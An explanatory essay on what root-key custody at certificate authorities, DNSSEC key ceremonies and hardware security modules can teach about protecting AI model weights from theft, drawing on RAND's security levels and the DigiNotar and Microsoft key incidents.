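# Offline root keys and hardware security modules as a model for protecting AI model weights

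## What are root keys, hardware security modules and model weights?

Certificate authorities are organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, and their ability to do so depends on a small number of secret values called root keys. An authority typically keeps its root keys in tamper-resistant devices with no network connection and uses them a few times a year in front of witnesses. For daily work, it uses lesser keys that it can replace. An AI company's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system, are also secrets whose theft would be very damaging. Organisations have protected root keys for decades, but protecting weights is a young field, so root key custody is a natural place to look for guidance.

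### How a browser checks a website

Keys for digital signatures come in pairs. The owner keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. To sign a message, the owner runs a calculation on the message and the private key, which produces a short piece of data called the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made with the matching private key and that nobody has changed the message since. Signing does not hide the message. The method works only as long as nobody can compute the private key from the public one.

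Suppose someone opens their bank's website, bank.example, over a café's wireless network. The browser has to confirm that the computer at the other end belongs to the bank and not to someone else in the café.

1. The bank's server sends a certificate. This is a small file that ties the name bank.example to a public key, gives an expiry date, and carries the signature of a certificate authority.
2. The browser checks that signature with the authority's public key. If anyone had altered the name or the key in the certificate, the check would fail.
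3. The server signs some data from this particular connection with its own private key, and the browser checks the result against the public key in the certificate. An impostor can copy the certificate, which is public, but cannot produce this signature.
4. The page loads over an encrypted connection.

Step 2 works only if the authority's public key can itself be trusted. In practice, the authority signs the bank's certificate with a subordinate key, a separate key that the root key has certified for limited use and that can expire or be revoked. The server sends its own certificate along with the subordinate key's certificate, which is signed with the root key. The chain ends there because the browser accepts any root public key on a list already installed by the maker of the browser or operating system.

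A root key is the private signing key at the top of a chain of trust, and every key below depends on it. Someone who copied a root key could issue a working certificate for almost any site, such as bank.example, and every browser with that root on its list would accept it. The remedy is to remove the root from browsers' lists, but browsers then also stop accepting the certificates of legitimate sites that depend on it.

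A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them internally, so that callers receive results but not the keys. For example, a server sends the HSM data to sign and receives a signature back. An attacker who takes over the server may be able to misuse the key by requesting signatures while they control the server, but should not be able to steal the key.

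### Weights and what it takes to run them

A large language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed plan of calculations, and weights, which are the numbers used in those calculations. During training, a program starts with more or less arbitrary weights and adjusts them until the model predicts a huge body of text well. The research organisation RAND (2024) estimated that the weights of the most advanced models already took up terabytes of storage, whereas a root key takes up a few thousand bytes at most.

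Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. Software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. Processors multiply those numbers by the weights in each of the model's layers, and the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. An answer of a few hundred words takes hundreds of passes through the model, and each pass uses the weights.

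A customer of a hosted model sees none of this. The customer sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, much as a caller of an HSM sends a document and gets a signature. The developer can therefore screen requests, filter answers, keep records and close the accounts of people who abuse the service.

All of that control depends on the developer having the only copies. According to RAND, a thief with the weights needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. The thief does not need the data, research or processors that went into training. In 2024, RAND put the price of inference at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. At RAND's price for inference, $78 million would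 buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These models and prices are old, but they illustrate that nearly all the expense comes before the weights exist.

The theft of model weights is a public safety concern because the stolen copy lacks some of the developer's safeguards. Filters, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to the copy. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the weights, but anyone who has the weights can weaken it with further training. The article *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, is about right in saying that a stolen model runs without some of its safety mechanisms and without any oversight by the company that built it.

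The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. A browser can refuse a certificate whose key the authority has revoked, but a stolen model runs on the thief's own machines, where it doesn't need the developer's permission. Further copies cost almost nothing to make. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. RAND reasoned that once a model is public, guarding particular copies of it has no value. A stolen model falls behind as newer ones overtake it, but it can still do whatever harm it could do on the day of the theft.

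### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from the same 2024 report. RAND wanted AI companies and governments to have a common way to describe how well a model is protected, and against whom. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere, and sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs to be very likely to thwart attackers in the class with the same number.

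| Level | Attacker class | Whom the level should stop |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1, amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | OC2, professional opportunists | Skilled individuals, and capable groups making a low-priority or untargeted attempt |
| SL3 | OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
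| SL4 | OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, in operations that the top countries can mount more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The rare operations in which a leading state commits dedicated teams and immense resources to one target |

To decide which defences belong at which level, RAND listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, bugged equipment and armed break-in. The experts helped to score each attack from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each class of attacker. RAND then put each defence in the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it protects against, meaning the attack scored above 1 for them.

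Each level adds to the measures of the one before. At SL2 the weights stay on servers and off personal devices, and a key management system holds the encryption keys. RAND left insiders out of the threat at SL2, but warned that they are one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 includes insiders, so it gives fewer people access, requires several people to approve sensitive actions, and uses software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy even for staff who work with them. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably out of reach for the three lower classes of attacker but within reach of at least one of the two state-level classes, so a company moving from SL3 to SL4 needs defences against attacks it could reasonably have ignored before.

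The evidence for the upper half of the scale is weaker than for the lower half. The experts agreed much more about what was feasible for OC1 to OC3 than for the state-level classes, and many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND thought its assessments might well underestimate the threat. It also described the lists as benchmarks to inform a security team's judgement, not as a standard that a company could certify itself against. So a claim that a company "is at SL3" is an expert's judgement about a complicated system.

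The scale is also limited to theft. RAND excluded misuse of a developer's legitimate interfaces, where an attacker gets harmful work out of a model without taking it. It included distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, because that amounts to acquiring the model by imitation.

### Where the leading labs stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The Reuters account of that article, published in The Jerusalem Post as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify it, and neither company immediately answered its questions. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the US National Security Council and has researched how well the two companies protect themselves, told the Financial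 Times that the two "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site. That is a fair objection to the exact rating. Much of what separates SL2 from SL3 is internal, such as how many employees can reach the weights and who has to approve that access, so an outsider could easily rate the company too high or too low.

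The objection is weaker against the larger finding, that neither company could reliably keep out a capable state. Anthropic appears to agree with that finding. According to Faisal, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, treats sophisticated insiders and state attackers with chains of previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and adds that no frontier developer meets that bar. RAND's level 3 is supposed to cover at least the disgruntled employee, so depending on how sophisticated an insider Anthropic had in mind, "just below level 3" may be close to the company's own description of itself.

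*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, gives a similar estimate for frontier AI companies in general, roughly SL3. Its evidence includes a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology. None of these accounts describes a theft of weights from either company.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do a lot more and that the law should require it. Mehta relays Rosen's explanation for why such rich companies, with so much to lose, have not gone further. They would have to cut systems off from outside networks, tighten control over their suppliers and restrict what their own employees can reach, and each of these steps could slow the development of new models.

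A certificate authority can accept restrictions like these on its root key with little inconvenience because it seldom needs the key. Theft of model weights would also be very damaging and very hard to undo, but an AI company needs its weights every time a customer asks a question, which raises the question of whether the same custody can work for both.

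## How does a certificate authority use a key that it keeps offline?

A certificate authority can keep its root key offline because that key signs very little. It certifies a few subordinate keys, which are kept in HSMs connected to the authority's servers and sign the certificates that websites use. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, issues millions of website certificates a day this way without signing any of them with a root key.

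### What the root signs, and what limits a subordinate

The certificate that the root key signs for a subordinate key also limits what that key may sign. The authority can restrict the subordinate key to website certificates or to names under a particular domain, or bar it from certifying further subordinates. Browsers check these limits and reject any certificate that exceeds them, even if its signature is valid.

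The subordinate's certificate also expires, usually years before the root's does. One of Let's Encrypt's root certificates is valid until 2035, while the subordinate certificates that this root signed in 2024 are valid for three years. Website certificates have the shortest lifetimes. Since March 2026 a new one may last at most 200 days, and the limit is due to fall to 47 days in 2029.

If a subordinate can no longer be trusted, the authority can revoke it before it expires by adding it to a list of cancelled certificates and signing that list with the root key. Browser makers also send out lists of revoked subordinates with software updates. A thief who copies a subordinate key can therefore issue false certificates within its scope until browsers learn of the revocation. The authority then certifies a new subordinate and reissues its customers' certificates. This is a lot of work, but the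 root stays on browsers' lists of trusted roots, so nobody has to change the software on a billion phones to install a new one.

The root key therefore has two regular uses, which are certifying a new subordinate every few years and signing the list of revoked subordinates. The CA/Browser Forum, a body of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets common rules for both in its Baseline Requirements. An authority must sign a new list at least once a year, and within 24 hours of revoking a subordinate. It has seven days to revoke a subordinate whose key has been compromised. Staff must be able to access an offline root key within days, even in a year when they had not planned to use it.

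The Forum's other rules on root keys are fairly short:

- The authority must keep the systems that hold the root offline, or cut off from all other networks.
- An authorised person must give a direct command for each certificate that the root signs, so no program can request one automatically.
- Backing up, storing or recovering the key takes at least two people in trusted roles, in a physically secure place.
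- When the authority creates a root key, it must follow a written script. A qualified auditor must watch, or the authority must film the whole process, and an auditor must then report on whether the authority followed the script.

These rules are minimums, and two people is a low minimum for a key this valuable. Their effectiveness depends on how an authority carries them out, and authorities mostly hold their ceremonies in private.

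### The DNS root key

The best public example is the Domain Name System's root key, which closely resembles a certificate authority's root key. The Domain Name System (DNS) is the internet's directory, which turns names such as bank.example into numerical addresses. It is organized as a tree, and the root zone at the top lists the servers responsible for .com, .org, .jp and so on. Computers called resolvers look names up for users, and an extension called DNSSEC lets them check signatures on the answers. Each check leads up the tree to the root zone's public key, which a resolver must already have, just as a browser must already have an authority's root public key.

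The root zone has a key for each of the two tiers. The key signing key (KSK), called the DNS root key here, signs only the list of keys that are valid for the zone. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names, controls this key and manages it through a function called IANA. The zone signing key, called the zone key here, signs everything else in the root zone. Verisign, the company that maintains the zone, owns this key and changes it every three months.

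ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) resembles a certificate authority's rules because, as it acknowledges, it is based on a document in which Verisign set out its practices for issuing certificates. Unlike a certificate authority's root key, the DNS root key issues no website certificates and isn't on browsers' lists of trusted authorities. It also has no revocation list for the zone key, because its signatures on that key expire within three weeks.

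### Ceremony 60

ICANN holds a ceremony every quarter and broadcasts it live. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026), the ceremony on 11 February 2026 was held in El Segundo, California, to sign the zone key for April to June and bring a backup HSM into service. The next ceremony, in April, was held at a second facility in Culpeper, Virginia, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026).

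IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) describes these buildings as having several controlled areas between the street and the ceremony room. A door in the ceremony room leads into a cage with two safes. One safe contains the HSMs, and the other contains small deposit boxes with the smartcards that activate the HSMs. Nobody may be alone in the ceremony room or the cage. IANA wrote this edition before it adopted its present HSMs, so some details may have changed, but the document gives the clearest account of who does what.

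| Role | What the person does or controls | Minimum for a signing |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | Runs the script and holds the guard key, one of the two keys that each deposit box needs | 1 |
| Internal witness | Accompanies the administrator and attests that everyone followed the script | 2 |
| Controller of the equipment safe | Knows the combination to the safe with the HSMs | 1 |
| Controller of the credentials safe | Knows the combination to the safe with the deposit boxes | 1 |
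| Crypto officer | Holds the other key to one deposit box | 3 of 7 |
| System administrator | Deals with equipment failures | 1 |

That makes at least nine people. Each facility has its own seven crypto officers, who come from the wider technical community and are not affiliated with ICANN or Verisign. They take home only a metal key, and the smartcards stay in the safe. IANA's public *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN for every smartcard to 11223344, so the protection comes from the locks and from the number of people needed to open them.

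The steps of a signing ceremony are set out in IANA's procedure and in CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*, an article by Duane Wessels of Verisign:

1. **Preparing the request.** A month or two beforehand, Verisign creates a file with the public keys that it wants signed for the next quarter and sends it to IANA. It signs each set of keys with the active zone key to prove that it has the private half.
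2. **Opening the safes.** The controllers open the two safes. Staff take out an HSM, a laptop, a disc with the laptop's operating system, and the officers' smartcards. The HSM and the cards are in sealed bags that would show if anyone had opened them.
3. **Starting the laptop.** The laptop starts from the disc, whose contents nobody can alter. For Ceremony 60, IANA published a copy of this operating system, so outsiders can inspect it.
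4. **Activating the HSM.** Three crypto officers' cards go into the HSM one at a time. Three officers must stay for as long as the HSM is active.
5. **Checking the request.** The laptop reads Verisign's file from a USB stick and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the file. It displays the hash as a list of 32 words. A Verisign representative, having shown identification and proof of employment, reads out the words for Verisign's own copy, and everyone compares them with the screen. The list for one ceremony in 2022 began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur".
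6. **Signing.** The administrator tells the program to go ahead. The HSM produces the signatures and the laptop saves them to a USB stick.
7. **Closing.** Staff switch off the HSM, seal the equipment and cards in bags, and lock them in the safes before anyone leaves. IANA usually sends the signatures to Verisign the next day.

Reading the words in step 5 protects against an attack that the HSM cannot detect. An HSM can prevent theft of the key it holds, but it cannot distinguish Verisign's zone key from an attacker's. If someone swapped the file on its way to the ceremony, the HSM would sign the attacker's key, and resolvers would accept that key as genuine. The attacker would have misused the HSM's key without stealing it, and only a comparison with Verisign's own copy of the file would reveal the swap.

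The published files from Ceremony 60 show that participants checked in from 9:15 a.m. and that the agenda ran until the end of a debrief at 4:15 p.m. The signing logs are time-stamped at about 12:06, 12:14 and 12:18, one for each of three runs. The signing took only minutes, and most of the day went on controlling and recording it and on work on the new HSM. There were three runs because ICANN was in the middle of replacing the DNS root key. Judging by the log names, one run kept the replacement at its current stage and the other two prepared signatures for backing out of it. With those signatures, Verisign could have backed out during the quarter without waiting for another ceremony.

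### A quarter's signatures in one session

IANA's procedure divides each quarter into nine slots of ten days, with any spare days added to the last one. The HSM makes one signature for each slot, valid for 21 days. For the second quarter of 2026, the first signature would run from 1 to 22 April and the second from 11 April to 2 May. The ninth would start on 20 June and expire on 11 July. Because the signatures overlap, the old one stays valid for a while if Verisign is late in switching to the next.

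A single signature valid for the whole quarter would be simpler but riskier. Suppose someone stole the zone key in April and Verisign replaced it. The thief could keep showing resolvers the old zone key with the DNS root key's signature on it until that signature expired. Short signatures expire at most three weeks after Verisign stops publishing new ones for the stolen key, while a quarter-long signature could last until July.

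Signing in advance is risky because anyone who has the finished signatures can run the zone without the DNS root key until those signatures expire. IANA's policy therefore forbids signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead. In an emergency, IANA may sign further in advance, but it must store the extra signatures securely and give them to Verisign only when they come within the limit. An operator that wants to hold fewer ceremonies has to authorize the online key for longer each time.

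IANA must also hold each ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter begins. For Ceremony 60 the deadline was 27 February, so the operators would have had about two weeks to spare if something had gone wrong.

### Quorum arithmetic

The three-of-seven rule for crypto officers is a quorum. If a key needs M of N cardholders, M of them must collude to misuse it, and it becomes unusable once N − M + 1 of them are lost. For a given N, a higher M therefore protects better against collusion but tolerates fewer losses.

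| Quorum, out of 7 | Number who must collude to misuse the key | Number whose loss makes it unusable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 |

The two numbers always add up to N + 1, which is eight here. Each extra person a thief has to recruit is therefore one fewer the operator can do without. The only way to improve both numbers is to appoint more cardholders, which gives the operator more people to find, vet and bring together.

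ICANN uses a second quorum for recovery. The HSMs' backups are encrypted, and a separate group of seven outsiders holds shares of the key that protects them. Any five shares are enough to rebuild that key. Adi Shamir published the classic way to split a secret like this in 1979. For example, suppose the secret is 5 and any two people out of three should be able to recover it. The person splitting the secret picks a random slope, such as 3, and takes the line y = 5 + 3x. The three shares are the points (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). Two points determine the line, and its value at x = 0 is the secret. One point doesn't reveal the secret, because lines through it can have any value at x = 0. A quorum of five uses a curve that takes five points to determine. Real systems do the same calculation with very large whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so that too few shares reveal nothing.

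The recovery shareholders would also need one of the encrypted backups, which stay in the secure facilities, but they could then get a copy of the DNS root key. The crypto officers' cards only make an HSM use the key. ICANN has thus set a higher quorum for recovering the key, which could allow theft, than for using it, which could allow misuse. It has also accepted that losing three shares would disable recovery, which is tolerable because the working HSMs still have the key and ICANN can issue new shares from them.

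The arithmetic leaves out other safeguards. Three corrupt crypto officers could do little by themselves, because their cards are in a safe inside a cage. Based on IANA's 2022 procedure, they would also need the ceremony administrator, an internal witness and both safe controllers, seven people in all.

On the other hand, insiders could activate the HSM without any crypto officers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) covers what happens if the officers can't come and the signatures are about to expire. If there is no time to postpone and no metal keys are available, staff film themselves drilling open the deposit boxes. The cards are inside and everyone knows the PIN, so the administrator, an internal witness and the two safe controllers could do the same without an emergency. They would leave broken locks, and probably camera footage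 and an alarm record. Requiring outside officers therefore makes it much harder for insiders to misuse the key secretly, but doesn't prevent them from misusing it.

ICANN needs a fallback like this because absences tend to coincide. If each of the seven officers independently had a one-in-five chance of missing a ceremony, five or more would be absent only about once in 200 ceremonies. But in 2020 the pandemic stopped officers from travelling at the same time, so ICANN had to replace in-person attendance with remote attendance, and ceremonies did not return to normal until 2022. A quorum protects well against unrelated absences and dishonesty, but much less well when one cause affects everybody, such as a travel ban or a single employer who can put pressure on all the cardholders. The risk of a shared employer is a good reason to choose officers from separate organisations, as IANA's policy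 requires.

### Replacing the DNS root key

Verisign changes the zone key every quarter, and hardly anyone notices. Changing the DNS root key is far harder because every resolver that checks signatures needs the new key before the switch. ICANN has changed the root key twice since signing began in 2010.

*The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) recounts that ICANN planned the first key change for October 2017 but postponed it for a year because confusing reports from resolvers left doubt about how many had the new key. After the change in 2018, ICANN planned to replace the key every three years, but the pandemic disrupted that schedule. ICANN generated a successor, KSK-2023, in April 2023 but never used it.

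The HSMs meant to protect KSK-2023 had reached the end of the manufacturer's support, so the key would have stayed in use after its hardware was no longer supported. *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) lists the key as abandoned for this reason. ICANN switched to HSMs from a different manufacturer and generated the replacement, KSK-2024, in April 2024, almost exactly a year after it generated KSK-2023. An offline key may need to stay in service for a decade, and its custodian has to plan for the hardware to go out of support before then.

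ICANN published KSK-2024 in the root zone on 11 January 2025, signed with the old root key. Many resolvers can add a new root key automatically, but only after they have seen it there, properly signed, for 30 days. If someone stole the old key and used it to announce a root key of their own, this wait would give the real operator a month to notice and respond. Wessels and Arends found that more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had adopted the new key after about 500 days. About 3.5% also still listed the original 2010 key, seven years after ICANN revoked it.

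KSK-2024 replaced the old key on 11 October 2026 and has signed the zone's keys since then, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. No one had to open a safe that day, because the signing session for the last quarter of the year had taken place on 12 August (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 62*, 2026). Verisign only had to start publishing the second slot's signature.

ICANN announced on 15 October that the change had gone to plan, though it was looking into reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, documented one such case. A year-old ASUS router with the manufacturer's latest software had only the old key, although ASUS had had 21 months to add the new one. The day after the change, the router could still look up Reddit's main address but not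 the addresses for Reddit's images. Cloudflare's and Google's resolvers found all of them. This is one user's test of one router, but it illustrates how a custodian can change a key correctly and still depend on thousands of other parties to install an update.

The old key remains a valid starting point for resolvers until 11 January 2027, when IANA plans to revoke it, and the operators can reverse the change until then. In future, IANA wants to publish each new key and keep it on standby for about two years before using it. Most resolvers would then already trust a spare if the current key had to be replaced quickly.

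### Who enforces the rules

Certificate authorities follow the CA/Browser Forum's rules because browser makers require it. To get its root on a browser's list, an authority must have an independent auditor examine it at least once a year, publish the result, and publicly report its own mistakes. If the browser maker loses confidence in the authority, it can stop trusting the authority's certificates. Those certificates then set off browser warnings, so few customers will buy them.

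In May 2025, Google announced that Chrome would by default stop accepting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese company, and Netlock, a Hungarian one. It cited repeated compliance failures and promised improvements that had not been made, but did not allege that anyone had stolen a key. Chrome went on accepting certificates that had appeared in public certificate logs by the end of July, which gave existing customers time to move to another authority. Because Chrome used the logs' dates, neither company could get round the ban by backdating a certificate.

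This threat is effective because websites can switch to another authority. It would not work against ICANN, because there is only one DNS root and a resolver that rejected its key could no longer check signatures from the root down. Audits partly make up for this. ICANN (2024) reported that the accounting firm RSM had examined its management of the DNS root key and found no exceptions, for the fourteenth year in a row. However, ICANN pays for those audits, and a clean result shows only that it followed its stated controls during the period examined.

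Public scrutiny may be the better check on ICANN. For Ceremony 60, it published the planned script, the copy annotated on the day, footage from three cameras, and the logs of the laptop and the HSM. The crypto officers also don't share an employer with the staff, and no contract requires them to attend. If they saw something wrong, they could refuse to take part, and ICANN would have to drill open their safe deposit boxes on camera.

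## What does a hardware security module protect against, and how has protection failed?

An HSM mainly protects private keys from being copied, because it has no command that outputs them in readable form. How well this works depends on the device's casing and software, and on how carefully its owner controls who can send it commands.

### Inside the device

The nShield 5s is an HSM on a circuit board that plugs into a server. Its manufacturer, Entrust, describes it in *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module* (2024), a document written for certification. A hard, opaque epoxy resin covers the chips, and data can enter and leave only through the connection to the server and a port for a smartcard reader. An attacker can sometimes get secrets out of a chip by using extreme temperatures or voltages to force errors, so the module shuts down if its temperature falls below 2 °C or rises above 95 °C,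 or if the supply voltage is too high or too low.

The server never needs to have the private key. When the server requests a new key, the module generates it from its own source of random noise and returns a reference to the key, called a handle. To get a signature, the server sends the handle and the data to sign. Each key also has a list of permitted uses, so its owner can create a key that can sign but not decrypt.

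The module accepts only a fixed set of commands. The main interface has nearly 70 services, from signing to reading the clock. One exports keys, but in the certified configuration it exports only public keys. An administrator has to erase the module's unprotected secrets before switching to a looser configuration.

Engineers call a private key like this non-exportable, although encrypted copies of it do leave the module. Without a copy, the owner would lose the key when the hardware failed. The nShield therefore encrypts the key and gives the encrypted file to the server, which can store it on an ordinary disk. A second module can decrypt the file only if it has the right secrets, which administrators load using a quorum of smartcards that hold Shamir shares. A thief who copies the server's disk gets only encrypted files.

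Secrets this small are also quick to destroy. The nShield's working keys disappear from memory when the power goes off, and a reset command erases the secrets in the module's permanent storage. Some HSMs erase their keys automatically when sensors detect that someone has opened the case. For the nShield 5s, Entrust relies on the resin and tells owners to inspect it for damage every month.

### What a certificate covers

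The US standards agency, NIST, sets federal requirements for these devices in a standard called FIPS 140-3, which has four levels. The testing laboratory atsec (2019) summarises the physical requirements as follows:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | An opaque cover or case that shows signs of any tampering |
| 3 | A strong case or coating that resists probing, a tamper response if someone opens a cover or door, and protection against extreme temperature and voltage or tests of how the module behaves under them |
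| 4 | An envelope around the module that detects and responds to tampering, active protection against extreme temperature and voltage, and measures against deliberately induced errors |

At levels 3 and 4, a module responds to tampering by erasing its secrets. The standard also covers more than the module's case. From level 2, for example, a module must check the role of anyone who uses it, according to *FIPS 140-3*, a guide from the certification consultancy Corsec.

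A laboratory tests each module and a government programme reviews the results. Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?* (2026) explains that the validation applies to a defined module. For the nShield 5s, this means particular hardware revisions and versions of the firmware, the software built into the device. Any other firmware needs its own validation, so an owner who installs an urgent security fix may have to run unvalidated firmware for a while.

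FIPS 140-3 lists features that a laboratory can check for each of its four security levels, and none of the levels assumes an attacker with a state's resources. RAND instead defines each of its security levels by the attacker it should stop. The part of NIST that publishes the testing rules works on protecting "other than national security-related information".

The nShield 5s is certified at level 3 overall, but its documentation marks the section on non-invasive attacks "not applicable". In these attacks, someone works out a key by taking measurements, such as of a chip's power consumption. The module may well resist some of these attacks, but its certificate isn't evidence that it does.

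### Why signatures do not give the key away

Even a perfect physical case would do little to protect a key that an attacker could work out from the signatures. An HSM may sign millions of times, so the signature scheme has to stay secure however many signatures an attacker collects.

In a Schnorr signature, for example, the private key is a number x. For each message, the module picks a new secret number k and publishes a scrambled version of k. It then hashes that scrambled version together with the message to get a number e, and publishes s = k + ex.

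Suppose x = 5, k = 8 and e = 3, so s = 23. An observer knows that k + 3x = 23, but x could be 5 with k = 8, or 4 with k = 11, and so on. Each new signature gives the observer another equation but also adds another unknown k, so after a million signatures there are a million equations and a million and one unknowns. Real systems use numbers with more than 70 digits, which wrap around as in Shamir's scheme.

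In principle, the scrambled version determines k, just as the public key determines x. The scheme is secure because nobody knows a practical way to undo the scrambling on an ordinary computer. Cryptographers require that an attacker who can get signatures on any number of messages of their choice still be unable to sign a new one. An AI model's answers carry no comparable guarantee.

The scheme fails if the module uses the same k twice. If k is 8 again and e is now 7, then s = 43. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 4x = 20, so the key x is 5. An HSM must therefore generate random numbers reliably as well as protect the key physically.

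The small size of the job also helps. A private key of this kind takes up 32 bytes, and the calculation is the same whatever the document contains. A device that performs a few fixed calculations is much easier to test thoroughly than one that runs arbitrary software.

### Theft and misuse

These measures protect against theft of the key, but not against its misuse. The module signs for anyone with the right credential, such as a password or a smartcard, so an attacker who has the credential can get signatures without stealing the key.

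Ryan Hurst, a security engineer, argues in Unmitigated Risk's *HSMs Largely Protect Keys from Theft Rather Than Abuse* that companies often guard the credentials that give servers access to an HSM badly, leaving them in files on the server and seldom changing them. An intruder can copy a credential and later use the HSM from any machine that can reach it over the network. The HSM's records are little help because they don't show which program made a request.

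Hurst still considers HSMs essential for long-lived keys such as an authority's root. Preventing theft also limits how long an attacker can sign. A thief with a copy of the key can sign until everyone stops accepting it, while an intruder who only misuses the key gets no new signatures once the owner shuts them out. But signatures the intruder already has remain valid until they expire or someone revokes them, so the owner needs to know what the HSM signed.

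### DigiNotar, 2011

The Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar kept its keys in an HSM in a highly secured room. In 2011 an intruder broke in over the network and used DigiNotar's own systems to issue false certificates. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) sets out the findings of an investigation by the security company Fox-IT.

An intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June. The servers that issued certificates had no direct connection to the internet, but the intruder tunnelled through other machines on the company's network and reached them by 1 July. The intruder created the first false certificate on 10 July, and that evening one server issued 198 in four hours. Fox-IT eventually identified 531 false certificates.

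Every key in the HSM required a smartcard to activate it, but DigiNotar left several active all the time so that its servers could automatically sign lists of revoked certificates. The intruder therefore did not need to steal a key. The root server also produced these lists, which indicates that DigiNotar's root keys were active and connected to the network too.

The exception was a key for certificates used in card payments. The intruder had taken over its server as well. DigiNotar told the investigators that the smartcard had been in a vault throughout, but couldn't produce records to prove it. Even so, this was the only group of keys that Fox-IT thought the intruder could not have misused. The HSM was the same for all the groups, so the absence of the card protected these keys.

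DigiNotar noticed false certificates on 19 July, when staff repaired an automatic test that checked issued certificates against the company's records. They revoked those certificates and believed they had contained the problem. They missed a certificate for Google's sites because the intruder had deleted its record.

On 28 August, a Gmail user reported a warning from Chrome, which ran an extra check on Google's certificates. By then, someone had been using the false certificate for weeks to intercept traffic meant for Google. Fox-IT counted about 298,000 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The attack needed only one false certificate, so limiting how many certificates the HSM could sign per hour would not have prevented it.

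Poor record-keeping made the damage much worse. The issuing servers stored their own logs, which the intruder could alter, and the HSM's logs disappeared whenever someone switched it off. Hoogstraaten and colleagues could not establish how many false certificates existed, and some might have looked almost identical to genuine ones. DigiNotar therefore couldn't revoke only the false certificates. The outcome was about as bad for the company as theft of the keys would have been, because browser makers stopped trusting it and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September.

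### The Microsoft signing key, 2023

In the Microsoft case, the attackers did have a copy of the signing key. When someone logs in to their email, an identity service issues a signed token that identifies them to the mail server. Anyone with the signing key can make such tokens for other people's accounts.

Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. The group used it in May and June 2023 to read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. These figures come from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the attack.

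The Board found that Microsoft had "insufficiently protected" the key, and that nobody knew how or when the group had obtained it. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it named a crash dump, a file of memory contents saved when a computer fails, as the likely source, but it later admitted that it had never found a dump containing the key. By March 2024 its leading theory was that staff errors had let the key leave the secure signing system and that the group then got it through an engineer's account. If so, a properly configured HSM would probably have prevented the theft, because the key would never have been in an ordinary server's memory.

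The theft was so damaging because two other limits on the key had failed:

- **Expiry.** Microsoft meant to retire the key in March 2021. But it replaced these keys by hand, and after that process contributed to a major outage, it stopped replacing them altogether. The Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued or automated the process.
- **Scope.** A consumer key should not have worked for government or company mail. A flaw in Microsoft's checks meant that it did, which opened essentially any account on the mail service.

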